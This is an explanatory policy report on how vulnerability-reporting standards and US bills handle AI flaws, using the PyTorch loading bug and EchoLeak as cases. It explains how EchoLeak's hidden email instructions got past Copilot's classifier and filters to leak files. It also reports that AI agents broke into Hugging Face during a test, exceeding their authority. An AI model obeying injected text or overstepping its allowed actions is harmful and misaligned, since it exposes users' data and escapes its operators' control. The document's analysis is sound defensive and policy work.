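# Whether vulnerability-reporting standards can accommodate AI security flaws, and how a multi-stakeholder review would decide

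## How software vulnerabilities are reported, numbered and scored

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to read data without permission (breaking confidentiality), change it (integrity) or put the product out of use (availability). Researchers who find one usually report it privately to whoever can repair it and publish once that party has had time to act, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each disclosed flaw a unique number, other shared schemes classify flaws by type and score their severity, and a US government database, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), collects the results.

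The people who built these schemes had conventional code in mind. AI systems contain a great deal of conventional code, but they can also fail in ways that can't be traced to a line of code, as when a language model follows an instruction hidden in an email. A 2024 US Senate bill would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convene companies, researchers, civil society and government to judge whether the existing standards can accommodate such flaws, and a 2026 House bill would set a broader version of this task. Judging this requires some understanding of how the standards handle a flaw that suits them, such as CVE-2025-32434. Although this flaw is in PyTorch, a software library that developers use to build and run neural networks, it is an ordinary coding bug.

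### From private report to fix

Developers save a trained PyTorch model to a file and load it with a function called torch.load. PyTorch originally relied on pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while it rebuilds the object, so loading a stranger's model could run a stranger's code. PyTorch's developers later added a setting, weights_only, that limits what a file may contain. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on the developers' forum, explains that with the setting on, files of plain tensors (the numerical arrays that make up a model) should load normally, but users have to approve other kinds of object one by one.

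Two security engineers at Alibaba Cloud found a way round the weights_only setting and presented it at the DEF CON security conference in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025). Even with the setting switched on, torch.load still accepted TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program. The engineers used TorchScript's internals to achieve remote code execution, meaning that whoever wrote the model file could run commands on the machine that loaded it.

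They reported the finding to PyTorch's maintainers, whose security policy, *SECURITY.md*, gives finders a reporting form on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. ISO/IEC 29147 (second edition 2018), the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, applies to this step. It covers a vendor's external work of receiving reports, coordinating with other affected vendors and deciding what to put in a public advisory. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111 (second edition 2019), covers the vendor's internal work of verifying a report, developing a remedy, releasing it and following up. An open-source project can follow these practices without having read either standard.

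Two US government documents cover the same step for the government's own systems. Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in 2020, requires federal civilian agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and accept reports from the public. NIST Special Publication 800-216, from 2023, recommends how the government should receive, coordinate and pass on such reports, and draws on the two ISO/IEC standards. Neither document governed the report to PyTorch, but if Zhou and Song had found the flaw on an agency's public server, the directive would have required the agency to accept their report.

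The maintainers then had to decide whether the report described a vulnerability at all, which was not obvious despite the severity score it eventually received. PyTorch's policy has a section on secure use that covers untrusted models, and the maintainers do not regard anything in that section as a vulnerability of PyTorch. A user who loads a stranger's file with the protection off is taking a known risk. In this case, however, the official documentation had treated loading with weights_only=True as safe, and users turned the setting on for that reason, according to the advisory reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. The maintainers acknowledged the flaw, probably because of this written assurance. Without it, the same behaviour could have passed for a risk that users accept. More recent documentation, on PyTorch's *torch.load* page, warns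 without qualification against loading data from an untrusted source.

The developers fixed the flaw in PyTorch 2.6.0, released on 29 January 2025 according to *Weekly Project News*, a newsletter about the project. PyTorch announced that the same release made weights_only the default. Neither the advisory nor the abstract of the conference talk gives the date of the private report, so outsiders cannot tell how long the maintainers took to fix the flaw.

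### The number, the weakness type and the score

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns a flaw its CVE number, or CVE ID. The CVE Program authorises each CNA to assign IDs within a stated scope. Software companies, open-source foundations, national response teams and research groups all act as CNAs. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, serves as the Program's secretariat, and a Board approves the rules. The rules in force in April 2025 were the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). The Board has revised them twice since, and the current *Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026.

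Under these rules, the CNA with the most fitting scope gets the first chance to number a flaw, and that CNA is often the product's supplier. For PyTorch, the CNA was GitHub. It reserved the ID on 8 April 2025, almost ten weeks after the fix shipped, and published the record on 18 April, according to the full record reproduced in GCVE's public database (GCVE, 2025).

A CNA should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within its scope. It doesn't need to run the exploit itself. If a supplier concludes that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, so the maintainers' acknowledgement largely settled the PyTorch case. A supplier's refusal carries less weight. If a flaw is already public and the CNA with the right of first refusal declines to number it or doesn't respond within 72 hours,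 a supervising organisation called a Root must make its own decision, and can direct another CNA to assign the ID.

The CNA also has to state the type or cause of the flaw, preferably with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of weakness types. GitHub chose CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. Deserialization means rebuilding an object from stored bytes, as torch.load does. The classification lets a developer who has never used PyTorch recognise the mistake and look for it elsewhere. Since August 2026, a CNA that cannot determine the type by publication may supply it later.

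The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. It is published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of such teams. A scorer answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and a published formula converts the answers into a score. GitHub's analysts answered that an attacker could work over a network, with little difficulty, and without an account or any action by a user, and that the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability would be high. Under CVSS version 4.0, these answers gave a score of 9.3, which is rated "critical". NIST's analysts later used version 3.1 and gave a score of 9.8.

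The scores' decimals can look more precise than the answers behind them justify. In January 2026 a second flaw in the same safeguard became public. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes how a malicious checkpoint (a saved model file) could corrupt memory when someone loaded it with weights_only on. The flaw scored 8.8 under version 3.1. Both attacks begin when someone loads a hostile file, and the two version 3.1 assessments differ in only one answer. The scorer of the 2026 flaw counted loading the file as user participation, while NIST's analysts, assessing the 2025 flaw, did not. That difference alone makes the 2026 score one point lower and its rating "high" instead of "critical".

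### Publication and enrichment

The flaw was published within an hour on 18 April 2025. The advisory appeared in GitHub's database at 15:19 UTC and the CVE record at 15:48. At 16:06 CISA added an assessment that listed no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and total technical impact. The flaw was in the NVD by 16:15. This order followed the CVE rules, which require a public account of a flaw to appear before its record or at the same time. GitHub published the record 29 minutes after the advisory, within the 72 hours a CNA has after disclosing an ID.

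NIST later enriched the CVE record, which means adding scores, weakness types and affected products in a form that other software can read. GitHub had already supplied a weakness type and a score, and NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) credits both to it. NIST's analysts added their own score of 9.8 and a standardised entry for the affected product. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) dates these additions to 28 May, 40 days after publication. The product entry matters because security scanners compare such entries with the software that an organisation has installed. GitHub had given the vendor as "pytorch", whereas NIST's entry has "linuxfoundation", after the foundation that hosts the project. A scanner that checks for only one of those names could miss the flaw.

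Other organisations then used the number in their own work, so none had to ask the others which PyTorch bug they meant. Red Hat's security team told customers in *CVE-2025-32434* that the flaw affected none of the company's supported products. On a tracker Red Hat runs for the community system Fedora, a contributor worked out in December 2025 that Fedora 42 was the only maintained release still exposed. Debian's long-term support team issued an updated package the same month.

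### Which of the documents are consensus standards

Circular A-119 of the US Office of Management and Budget, last revised in 2016, defines "voluntary consensus standard" and tells federal agencies to use such standards in place of ones written only for government, unless that would be impractical or contrary to law. A standard qualifies by how it was developed, and the circular has no list of approved bodies. The process must be open to interested parties, balance their interests so that none dominates, give them due process (including notice and time to comment), offer an appeal, and end in consensus. Consensus means general agreement after an attempt to resolve objections, though not necessarily unanimity. "Voluntary" means that nobody has to adopt the standard, although a regulator or a contract can make it compulsory later.

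Few of the documents in the PyTorch case clearly meet the test.

| Document or practice | Who is responsible | Its part in the PyTorch case | Standing under Circular A-119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 29147 | ISO and IEC, through national standards bodies | Model for receiving reports and publishing advisories | Voluntary consensus standard |
| ISO/IEC 30111 | ISO and IEC, through national standards bodies | Model for verifying and repairing the flaw | Voluntary consensus standard |
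| CVE numbering rules | CVE Board | Decided whether the flaw got a number, and from whom | Programme rules, made after consultation |
| CWE | MITRE, with outside contributors | Supplied the weakness type | Maintained list |
| CVSS | FIRST | Supplied the severity score | Industry specification; arguable |
| NVD enrichment | NIST | Added the second score and the product entry | Agency practice |
| NIST SP 800-216 | NIST | None directly | Government guidance |
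| BOD 20-01 | CISA | None directly | Compulsory directive for federal civilian agencies |

The CVE rules come closer to meeting the circular's test than their label suggests. In a message on the adoption of version 4.0, the CVE Program said the rewrite began in mid-2022 and included long comment periods for participants, two weeks of public comment and a Board vote. The present rules require the Board to give notice of a change, take participants' views into account and decide by a transparent process. But only the Program's participants have the right to propose changes, and the Board decides on them. A CNA can dispute its scope, and anyone can dispute an individual record, but the rules provide no way to appeal a change to the rules themselves. It is harder to judge whether CVSS was developed with balance and due process in the circular's sense. A working group at FIRST, a membership body,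 drafts the specification, and FIRST put version 4.0 out for public comment before publishing it in 2023.

This matters for any review whose mandate covers only "voluntary consensus standards". Strictly read, that mandate would include the two ISO/IEC documents, which cover how a vendor should handle a report once it arrives. It would exclude the rules for deciding whether a misbehaving model has a vulnerability, the list used to classify the vulnerability by type, and the NIST practice that determines what a scanner will find. AI flaws are most likely to be held up at these steps. The reviewers could read the mandate broadly, or its drafters could name the other documents. Otherwise, reviewers might correctly report that the consensus standards accommodate AI flaws even though those flaws were not being assigned numbers.

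### Two definitions of "vulnerability"

The ISO/IEC standards and the CVE rules define a vulnerability differently. ISO/IEC 29147 defines it as behaviour of a product or service that violates an explicit or implicit security policy. The CVE definition has two parts, separated by a semicolon. The first describes a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is much closer to the ISO/IEC wording and describes "conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

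The punctuation leaves unclear whether a flaw must fit both halves of the definition or only one. Other parts of the CVE Program's rules support the broader reading, because their examples of a security impact include greater access for an attacker, reduced availability and other violations of security policy. The CVE wording is also wider than the ISO/IEC wording in one respect, because a condition that allows a violation can qualify before any violation occurs. CNAs therefore treat many insecure default settings as vulnerabilities.

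Both definitions depend on the term "security policy", and for a conventional product the policy is usually clear. For PyTorch, it was a statement in the documentation that one way of loading files was safe. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent may be the developer's list of things the model should refuse to do, and people can reasonably disagree over whether that is a security policy. Under the CVE rules, a CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign the ID, so that people at least have a way to refer to the problem.

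### Five assumptions

The PyTorch flaw went through every step without difficulty because it had five features that the documents largely assume. It affected an identifiable product and version, the supplier could fix it, its effect was reproducible, it breached a security property, and publishing it made the public safer. No single document lists all five, but they follow from what the people at each step need to do their part.

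To publish a record, GitHub had to name at least one product, with details such as supplier, version and date. This was easy for PyTorch. OSV lists 38 affected releases, from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1, and an administrator can check in seconds whether a machine runs one of them. The version number works as an identifier because every copy of a release contains the same code, and any change to the code gets a new number.

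The assumption that a supplier can fix the flaw is strongest in the ISO/IEC standards, which address vendors and describe a process that leads to a remedy. The CVE rules are looser. CNAs should number a flaw whether or not a fix exists, and should normally do so even for products that suppliers no longer support. However, the rules for counting flaws still depend on fixes. Two problems that can be fixed independently should get two IDs, and a CNA that is unsure whether they are separable should assign one. The PyTorch flaw, which the maintainers fixed in one release, has one ID. If a problem has no discrete fix, it is hard to see how a CNA would decide whether to count it as one vulnerability or many.

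A vendor verifies a report by trying to reproduce the flaw, whereas a CNA needs only reasonable evidence of it. With conventional code, a flaw that meets the CNA's standard can usually be reproduced too, since a malicious file that ran commands on Zhou and Song's copy of version 2.5.1 should do the same on a maintainer's copy. The maintainers can also use the file to test the repair. If it fails on version 2.6.0, that route is closed. The test would be much weaker for a flaw that appears in three attempts out of ten, because an attack could fail by chance even if the fix hadn't worked.

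The flaw also breaches a security property. CNAs should not count a condition as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, and running an attacker's commands on someone else's machine is a very clear impact. GitHub's analysts rated the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as "high" for all three. The flaw meets both parts of the CVE definition and also meets the ISO/IEC definition, so nobody had to choose between the two definitions.

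The numbering rules are based on the belief that publication makes the public safer. If nobody discloses a flaw, the CNA must reject the ID, and a CNA should disclose any flaw that could do significant harm or that requires other people to act. Publication also informs attackers, but defenders are expected to gain more from it. That was probably true for the PyTorch flaw, because the fixed version had already been available for 79 days. OpenCVE shows no entry for the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and an automated forecast in the GCVE data, dated June 2026, put the probability of exploitation at 0.43%. Neither the catalogue nor the forecast would reflect an attack that nobody noticed, so they are only weak evidence that publication did no harm.

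There is more direct evidence that it did some good. The developers of vLLM, a program for running large language models, had earlier addressed a malicious-model flaw in it by turning on weights_only. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, which reproduces their later advisory, explains that this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. The developers pointed users to the new PyTorch advisory, and people who had installed the earlier fix and thought they were protected learned that they also had to upgrade PyTorch.

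## The review drafted in Congress, from the Secure AI Act to H.R. 9333

In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner (a Virginia Democrat) and Thom Tillis (a North Carolina Republican) proposed a bill to have NIST review the reporting standards. They argued that the government had to change how it tracks vulnerabilities because attacks on AI systems often look nothing like attacks on ordinary software, as Warminsky reported in *It's time to rethink the national vulnerabilities database for the AI era*. Congress did not pass the bill. Two House bills have followed. The first left out the review, and the second would let NIST build a separate database for AI flaws.

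### Section 4(c) of the Secure AI Act

Section 4(c) of the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 4230) proposed the review. NIST's director would have had to start a multi-stakeholder process within 30 days of enactment. In such a process, companies, researchers, civil society and government hold a series of meetings to seek agreement, and the convener does not dictate the result. The participants would have evaluated whether existing voluntary consensus standards for vulnerability reporting "effectively accommodate" AI security vulnerabilities. The director would then have had 180 days from the date the evaluation "is carried out" to report to eight congressional committees.

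The bill sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation. Had it become law on 1 January 2025, NIST would have had to open the process by the end of that month. On the natural reading, the 180 days allowed for the report would not have started until the evaluation was over, so the meetings could have gone on for years. But "carried out" might refer to the day the work begins, in which case the report would have been due about seven months after enactment.

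The bill's scope also changes from clause to clause. The evaluation covers only voluntary consensus standards, the report covers "processes and standards", and the duty to act on the report depends on processes alone. NIST's director could therefore find the standards adequate and still conclude that AI flaws were getting stuck at the numbering or enrichment stage. But the bill would not require the participants to look at those stages first.

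If NIST's director concluded that the processes fell short, the bill would require an update, including to Binding Operational Directive 20-01 on federal agencies' disclosure policies. The director would have to consult the Office of Management and Budget and "the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", who, read literally, is the same person. The drafters probably meant to give this job to the director of CISA, the agency that issued the directive. As written, the bill would have NIST start revising a directive that only the Department of Homeland Security can change.

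Separately from the review, Section 3(a) would give NIST 180 days to start updating the NVD's procedures so that the database takes in AI security vulnerabilities as far as practicable. Section 4(b) would give CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, the same deadline to start updating that program's procedures for the same purpose. Each agency would also have to identify any characteristics that make its system unsuitable for some AI vulnerabilities, and develop another way of handling those vulnerabilities. Neither agency would have to wait for the review, so both might decide how to handle AI vulnerabilities while the participants were still discussing the question. CISA would also need the CVE Board's cooperation.

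Under the bill, NIST would also have set up a voluntary public database of AI incidents within a year, and the National Security Agency would have opened an AI security centre with a test-bed for outside researchers.

### H.R. 9720 drops the review of standards

On 20 September 2024 Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced H.R. 9720, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. At the committee's markup, the meeting at which members amend and vote on a bill, Ross called the Senate bill companion legislation, according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024). The two bills have much in common, but H.R. 9720 does not call for an evaluation of consensus standards or require changes to the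 CVE Program.

It keeps the task of updating the NVD, but only "as appropriate" and with no deadline. It adds a duty to support new standards and guidance on managing AI vulnerabilities. Participants in a multi-stakeholder process would still meet, but they would consider whether and how NIST should collect voluntary reports of "substantial" AI security and safety incidents, and NIST would report to Congress within three years. This is a different problem from the one in section 4(c), because a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone has used it, and the standards for reporting vulnerabilities are meant to work before an incident occurs.

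The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9720 by voice vote five days after its introduction. Open States' record of the bill, *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), shows no action after that. Both 2024 bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### H.R. 9333 and the choice of database

Ross and Beyer tried again on 18 June 2026, this time with Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican. They introduced H.R. 9333, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). A week later the Science Committee replaced the bill's text with a substitute from Ross and sent it to the full House by 29 votes to none, according to the committee's account of the markup. The committee also approved most of the other AI bills that day unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

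The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, run a programme for the voluntary reporting, collection and tracking of AI flaws. NIST "shall seek to convene" industry, academia, non-profits, standards bodies, civil society and other agencies to do much of the groundwork. They would first consider definitions of nine terms as they apply to AI: vulnerabilities, failure modes, accidents, failures, hazards, catastrophes, misuse, incidents and adverse events. They would also classify security flaws and safety flaws, work on ranking flaws by severity, and develop norms on when it is appropriate to publish a flaw. In developing those norms, they would have to revisit an assumption behind the CVE rules, that publishing a vulnerability makes the public safer.

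NIST would also have to provide a national database, and its director would choose whether to build a new one or modify an existing one. The substitute does not name the NVD, the CVE Program or voluntary consensus standards, and requires only that the director consider whether the new infrastructure can work with existing standards and systems. To choose sensibly, the director would have to judge whether an existing database can hold AI flaws, which is a reduced version of the senators' question. But the bill would not require the director to publish an evaluation or even give reasons for the choice.

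NIST could run the database itself or hand it to a university, a research institution or a consortium of them. The bill defines a research institution as the Small Business Act does, which includes non-profit institutions and federally funded research centres. MITRE, the CVE Program's secretariat, might therefore qualify. A separate database under a new operator could suit flaws that have no product version or discrete fix. But security teams could also have to check two databases, and people who find flaws could be unsure where to report one that is partly conventional, such as a coding bug that an attacker reaches through a chatbot.

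NIST would have to report to Congress within three years of enactment, describing the database and the findings from the meetings. The substitute authorises no money for this work. It also drops the condition in H.R. 9720 that made NIST's duties "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would have to do the work whether or not Congress funded it.

H.R. 9333 had apparently not reached a floor vote by the start of December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the Science Committee's AI bills had reached the floor, though the article does not list them by number. Obernolte told an industry conference the same day that the wider AI package could be combined for a vote in December. The House then went into recess until after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers, according to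 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If H.R. 9333 does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, as the 2024 bills did. Ross's party will then control the House, which may make it easier to reintroduce the bill.

### A coding bug, a jailbreak and a runaway agent

The three bills define their subject differently, so each would give a reviewer or a database a different set of problems to deal with. The Senate bill covers weaknesses in an AI system that a third party could exploit, without authorisation, to subvert the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. H.R. 9720 requires no particular kind of damage. It includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, and weaknesses that could be triggered by accident as well as exploited on purpose. Most of the wording of H.R. 9720's definition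 matches FIPS 200, a 2006 NIST security standard for federal systems.

H.R. 9333 uses "flaw" instead of "vulnerability", a term AI researchers had already proposed for this purpose. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or "other undesirable effects" of using an AI system. The definition requires neither malicious intent nor harm. Its wording is close to the second half of the CVE definition, except that the policy doesn't have to be a security policy.

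| | S. 4230 (2024) | H.R. 9720 (2024) | H.R. 9333 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch loading flaw | Yes, if a library counts as an AI system | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Jailbreak that produces forbidden content | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, if the developer's refusal rules are a policy |
| Agent that exceeds its authority with no attacker | Only if an outsider could exploit the same weakness | Probably, as an accidental trigger | Yes, if the limits on the agent are a policy |

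The PyTorch flaw is the easiest to classify, because it was a clear breach of security. The only doubt is whether a software library is an "AI system". The Senate bill does not define the term. Both House bills use a definition from the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law on federal agencies' use of AI. That definition covers software that uses machine learning, including software whose main purpose is to develop AI, so PyTorch probably fits. But it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A flaw in an AI assistant built into office software might therefore fall outside both House bills, even though many people will use AI in that form.

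A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Suppose a user with an account gets a chatbot to write instructions for making a poison. The user is entitled to use the service, so it is not obvious that this person is a "third party" acting "without authorization". Nor has the user read anyone's private data or put the service out of action. The best argument for including jailbreaks under the Senate bill is that the user has subverted the integrity of the model's behaviour. The bill's list of example techniques does little to settle whether jailbreaks are covered. It names data poisoning, evasion, privacy-based attacks and abuse attacks, the same four headings that NIST used in its January 2024 taxonomy of attacks on AI. When NIST announced the taxonomy, it described abuse attacks as planting false information in a source, such as a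 web page, that an AI system later reads, which is much closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking.

The jailbreak is easier to include under H.R. 9720, because the user deliberately exploits a weakness in the model's controls and the bill's coverage does not depend on what was damaged. Under H.R. 9333, inclusion depends mainly on whether the developer's rules on refusals are a policy related to safety, and it would be hard to argue that they aren't.

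A recent example of the third case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that act on a computer with some independence, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The relevant weakness is in the agents and the controls around them, rather than in Hugging Face's systems, and no outsider exploited it. The Senate definition would cover that weakness only if an outsider *could* exploit it, perhaps by deliberately prompting the same behaviour. The Senate bill's separate incident database might have recorded the break-in as a safety incident if it endangered property, but the review of reporting standards would have had no clear reason to consider it. Both House definitions seem to cover the case, because H.R. 9720 allows for accidental triggers and H.R. 9333 does not require malicious intent.

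The 2026 definition also covers much more. A chatbot that insults a customer or confidently gives wrong tax advice arguably violates an implicit policy about undesirable effects. The committee's substitute leaves the convened group to decide which flaws the database should consider. That group would also define "vulnerability", perhaps as narrowly as the senators did, calling a jailbreak "misuse" and an overreaching agent a "failure". H.R. 9333 therefore guarantees that these cases will be discussed, but does not settle whether anyone should number or score them like software vulnerabilities.

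### The case for the bills, and who would do the work

Supporters of all three bills start from the difference between AI and other software. Obernolte told colleagues in 2024 that AI systems tend to be less deterministic and less well understood. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, backed H.R. 9720, arguing that AI-specific vulnerabilities differ from cybersecurity vulnerabilities and that nobody systematically tracks them. ITIF also wanted a common international standard for reporting and naming them. In *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, an announcement from Rep. Deborah Ross's office, Beyer argued that a central place for reports would allow a timely and coordinated response. The announcement describes a programme for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The substitute is broader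 because it does not limit who may report.

Beyer has also expressed doubts about voluntary reporting. In September 2026 he and nine other representatives, including Obernolte, noted in a letter that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in. They wrote that the country could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. H.R. 9333 would improve the place where reports go, but companies could still choose not to send them. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a rival bill on the day of the markup, H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces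 AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill focuses on incidents and dangerous capabilities at a few companies, so it would be of little use to a researcher who wants to report a jailbreak.

Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, supported H.R. 9720 in committee but objected to its undefined terms. The Supreme Court had recently ended Chevron deference, the practice by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Posey thought elected members should therefore set the scope themselves. H.R. 9333 instead leaves nine terms to be defined after enactment. This is reasonable because experts disagree about the terms and a definition in statute is hard to correct, but members would be voting for a database without knowing what it will contain.

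Posey also wanted the process to exclude standards organisations from China and other adversaries. That would complicate any effort to produce an international standard, because China's national standards body is a member of ISO.

The most practical objection is that NIST may lack the capacity for the review. In February 2024 the agency temporarily stopped enriching CVE records. Tanya Brewer, who managed the NVD, blamed budget cuts, flat staffing and a steep rise in email. Ross acknowledged these problems at the 2024 markup and said she and her colleagues were looking for ways to get NIST the money.

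The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimates that the bill would cost $3 million over the five years to 2029. The office assumed that NIST would need three employees, at an average of $250,000 each in 2025, to handle definitions, guidance, meetings and changes to an existing database. That estimate looks low for H.R. 9333, which adds work on detection methods and severity measures and may require a new database. Someone would also have to read the reports, and three people could not examine many jailbreaks if each jailbreak took several attempts to reproduce.

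NIST may not have enough AI specialists to spare for the review. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Science Committee in July that the government struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more elsewhere. A companion bill would give the centre $20 million a year. Obernolte thought it would eventually need about $100 million, but withdrew an amendment to that effect. None of this money is earmarked for H.R. 9333, and NIST is already consulting on the future of the NVD without any of these bills.

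### What Executive Order 14306 already requires

Executive Order 14306, which President Trump signed on 6 June 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to add the management of "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" to their agencies' existing vulnerability-management processes. This includes tracking and reporting incidents and sharing indicators of compromise, the technical traces of a break-in.

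The order relies on those agencies' existing processes to handle AI vulnerabilities, without requiring an evaluation of whether they can, as section 4(c) would have. Its passage on AI also doesn't define these vulnerabilities. An agency could safely include the PyTorch flaw, but it would have to decide for itself whether to include a jailbreak or an agent that exceeded its instructions.

The order offers less to researchers outside government. The same passage directs NIST to help open existing datasets for research on cyber defence, which does not involve the NVD. Homeland Security's task extends to CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, so the department could cite the order to press for changes there, but the order does not require it to. The CNAs and the CVE Program still decide whether a reported AI flaw gets a CVE number.

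## EchoLeak and the numbering of prompt-injection attacks

Microsoft is a CNA for its own products, so when outside researchers showed that an email could make its AI assistant leak company files, it had to decide whether the problem deserved a CVE number. It assigned CVE-2025-32711 and published the record on 11 June 2025. The flaw, which the researchers named EchoLeak, is a case of prompt injection, an attack in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Companies have assigned CVE numbers to several other prompt injections, but they have declined to treat some as vulnerabilities, including at least one with worse reported consequences than EchoLeak.

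### Five months from report to record

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's material. It searches the user's emails, files, shared sites and Teams chats, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's input. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so a stranger's text can end up in that input.

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security start-up Aim Security, spent about three months working out how Copilot operates, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. They then wrote an email containing instructions that Copilot followed when an employee asked it a question that caused it to retrieve the message. Copilot gathered private data and put it in its answer in a form that made the employee's software send the data to an outside server. The employee didn't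 have to open the email or click on anything.

The attack could leak anything in the model's input. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, lists the chat history, any documents that Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The finders knew of no setting that an administrator could have changed to prevent the attack.

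Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved the CVE ID on 9 April and attempted a fix the same month, but found further problems in May before completing the repair. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed some of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem. Aim published its research only after the fix was complete.

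Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said it had done so before the flaw affected any customer, a claim outsiders largely have to take on the supplier's word. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research tool. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer monitoring its own computers could have missed the theft.

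The public record of EchoLeak contains little detail. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft's description is one sentence about "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information, with no mention of email. The version field contains only a dash, a tag marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, and no one is credited with the discovery. On 10 July, NIST's analysts added a severity score lower than Microsoft's and a product entry that also lacks a version. A separate change history, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows that the record had no link to Aim's report until 4 August, almost eight weeks after publication. Until then, someone relying on the record would have learned that Copilot could leak data, but not how.

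### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Copilot, Microsoft's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email are all part of that sequence, and the model predicts what should come next from all of it. Microsoft can label the email as outside material and train the model to ignore instructions in it. These measures make the model less likely to obey the email, but don't guarantee that it won't.

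*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based largely on Aim's account, describes three defenses Microsoft had in place beyond the model itself: a classifier that looked for hostile prompts, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that limited which sites the page could contact. The attack got past all three. The classifier's task was the hardest, because the email read like ordinary instructions to a colleague. The other two were conventional controls with gaps that an engineer could find and close.

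Aim described EchoLeak as the first attack on a major AI application to need no click. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, found it less novel. His short commentary on Aim's report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in "a dozen different products". In his view, the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out, as many useful assistants do.

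EchoLeak fits even the Senate bill's narrow definition of an AI security vulnerability. The attacker is an outsider with no right to use Copilot, unlike a user who jailbreaks a chatbot, and the attack breaks the confidentiality of someone else's data.

### GitLab's flaw and its weakness type

GitLab, which runs a platform for storing code and tracking development work, had published a record for a similar flaw four months earlier. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs), according to MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), the official record of CVE-2024-3303.

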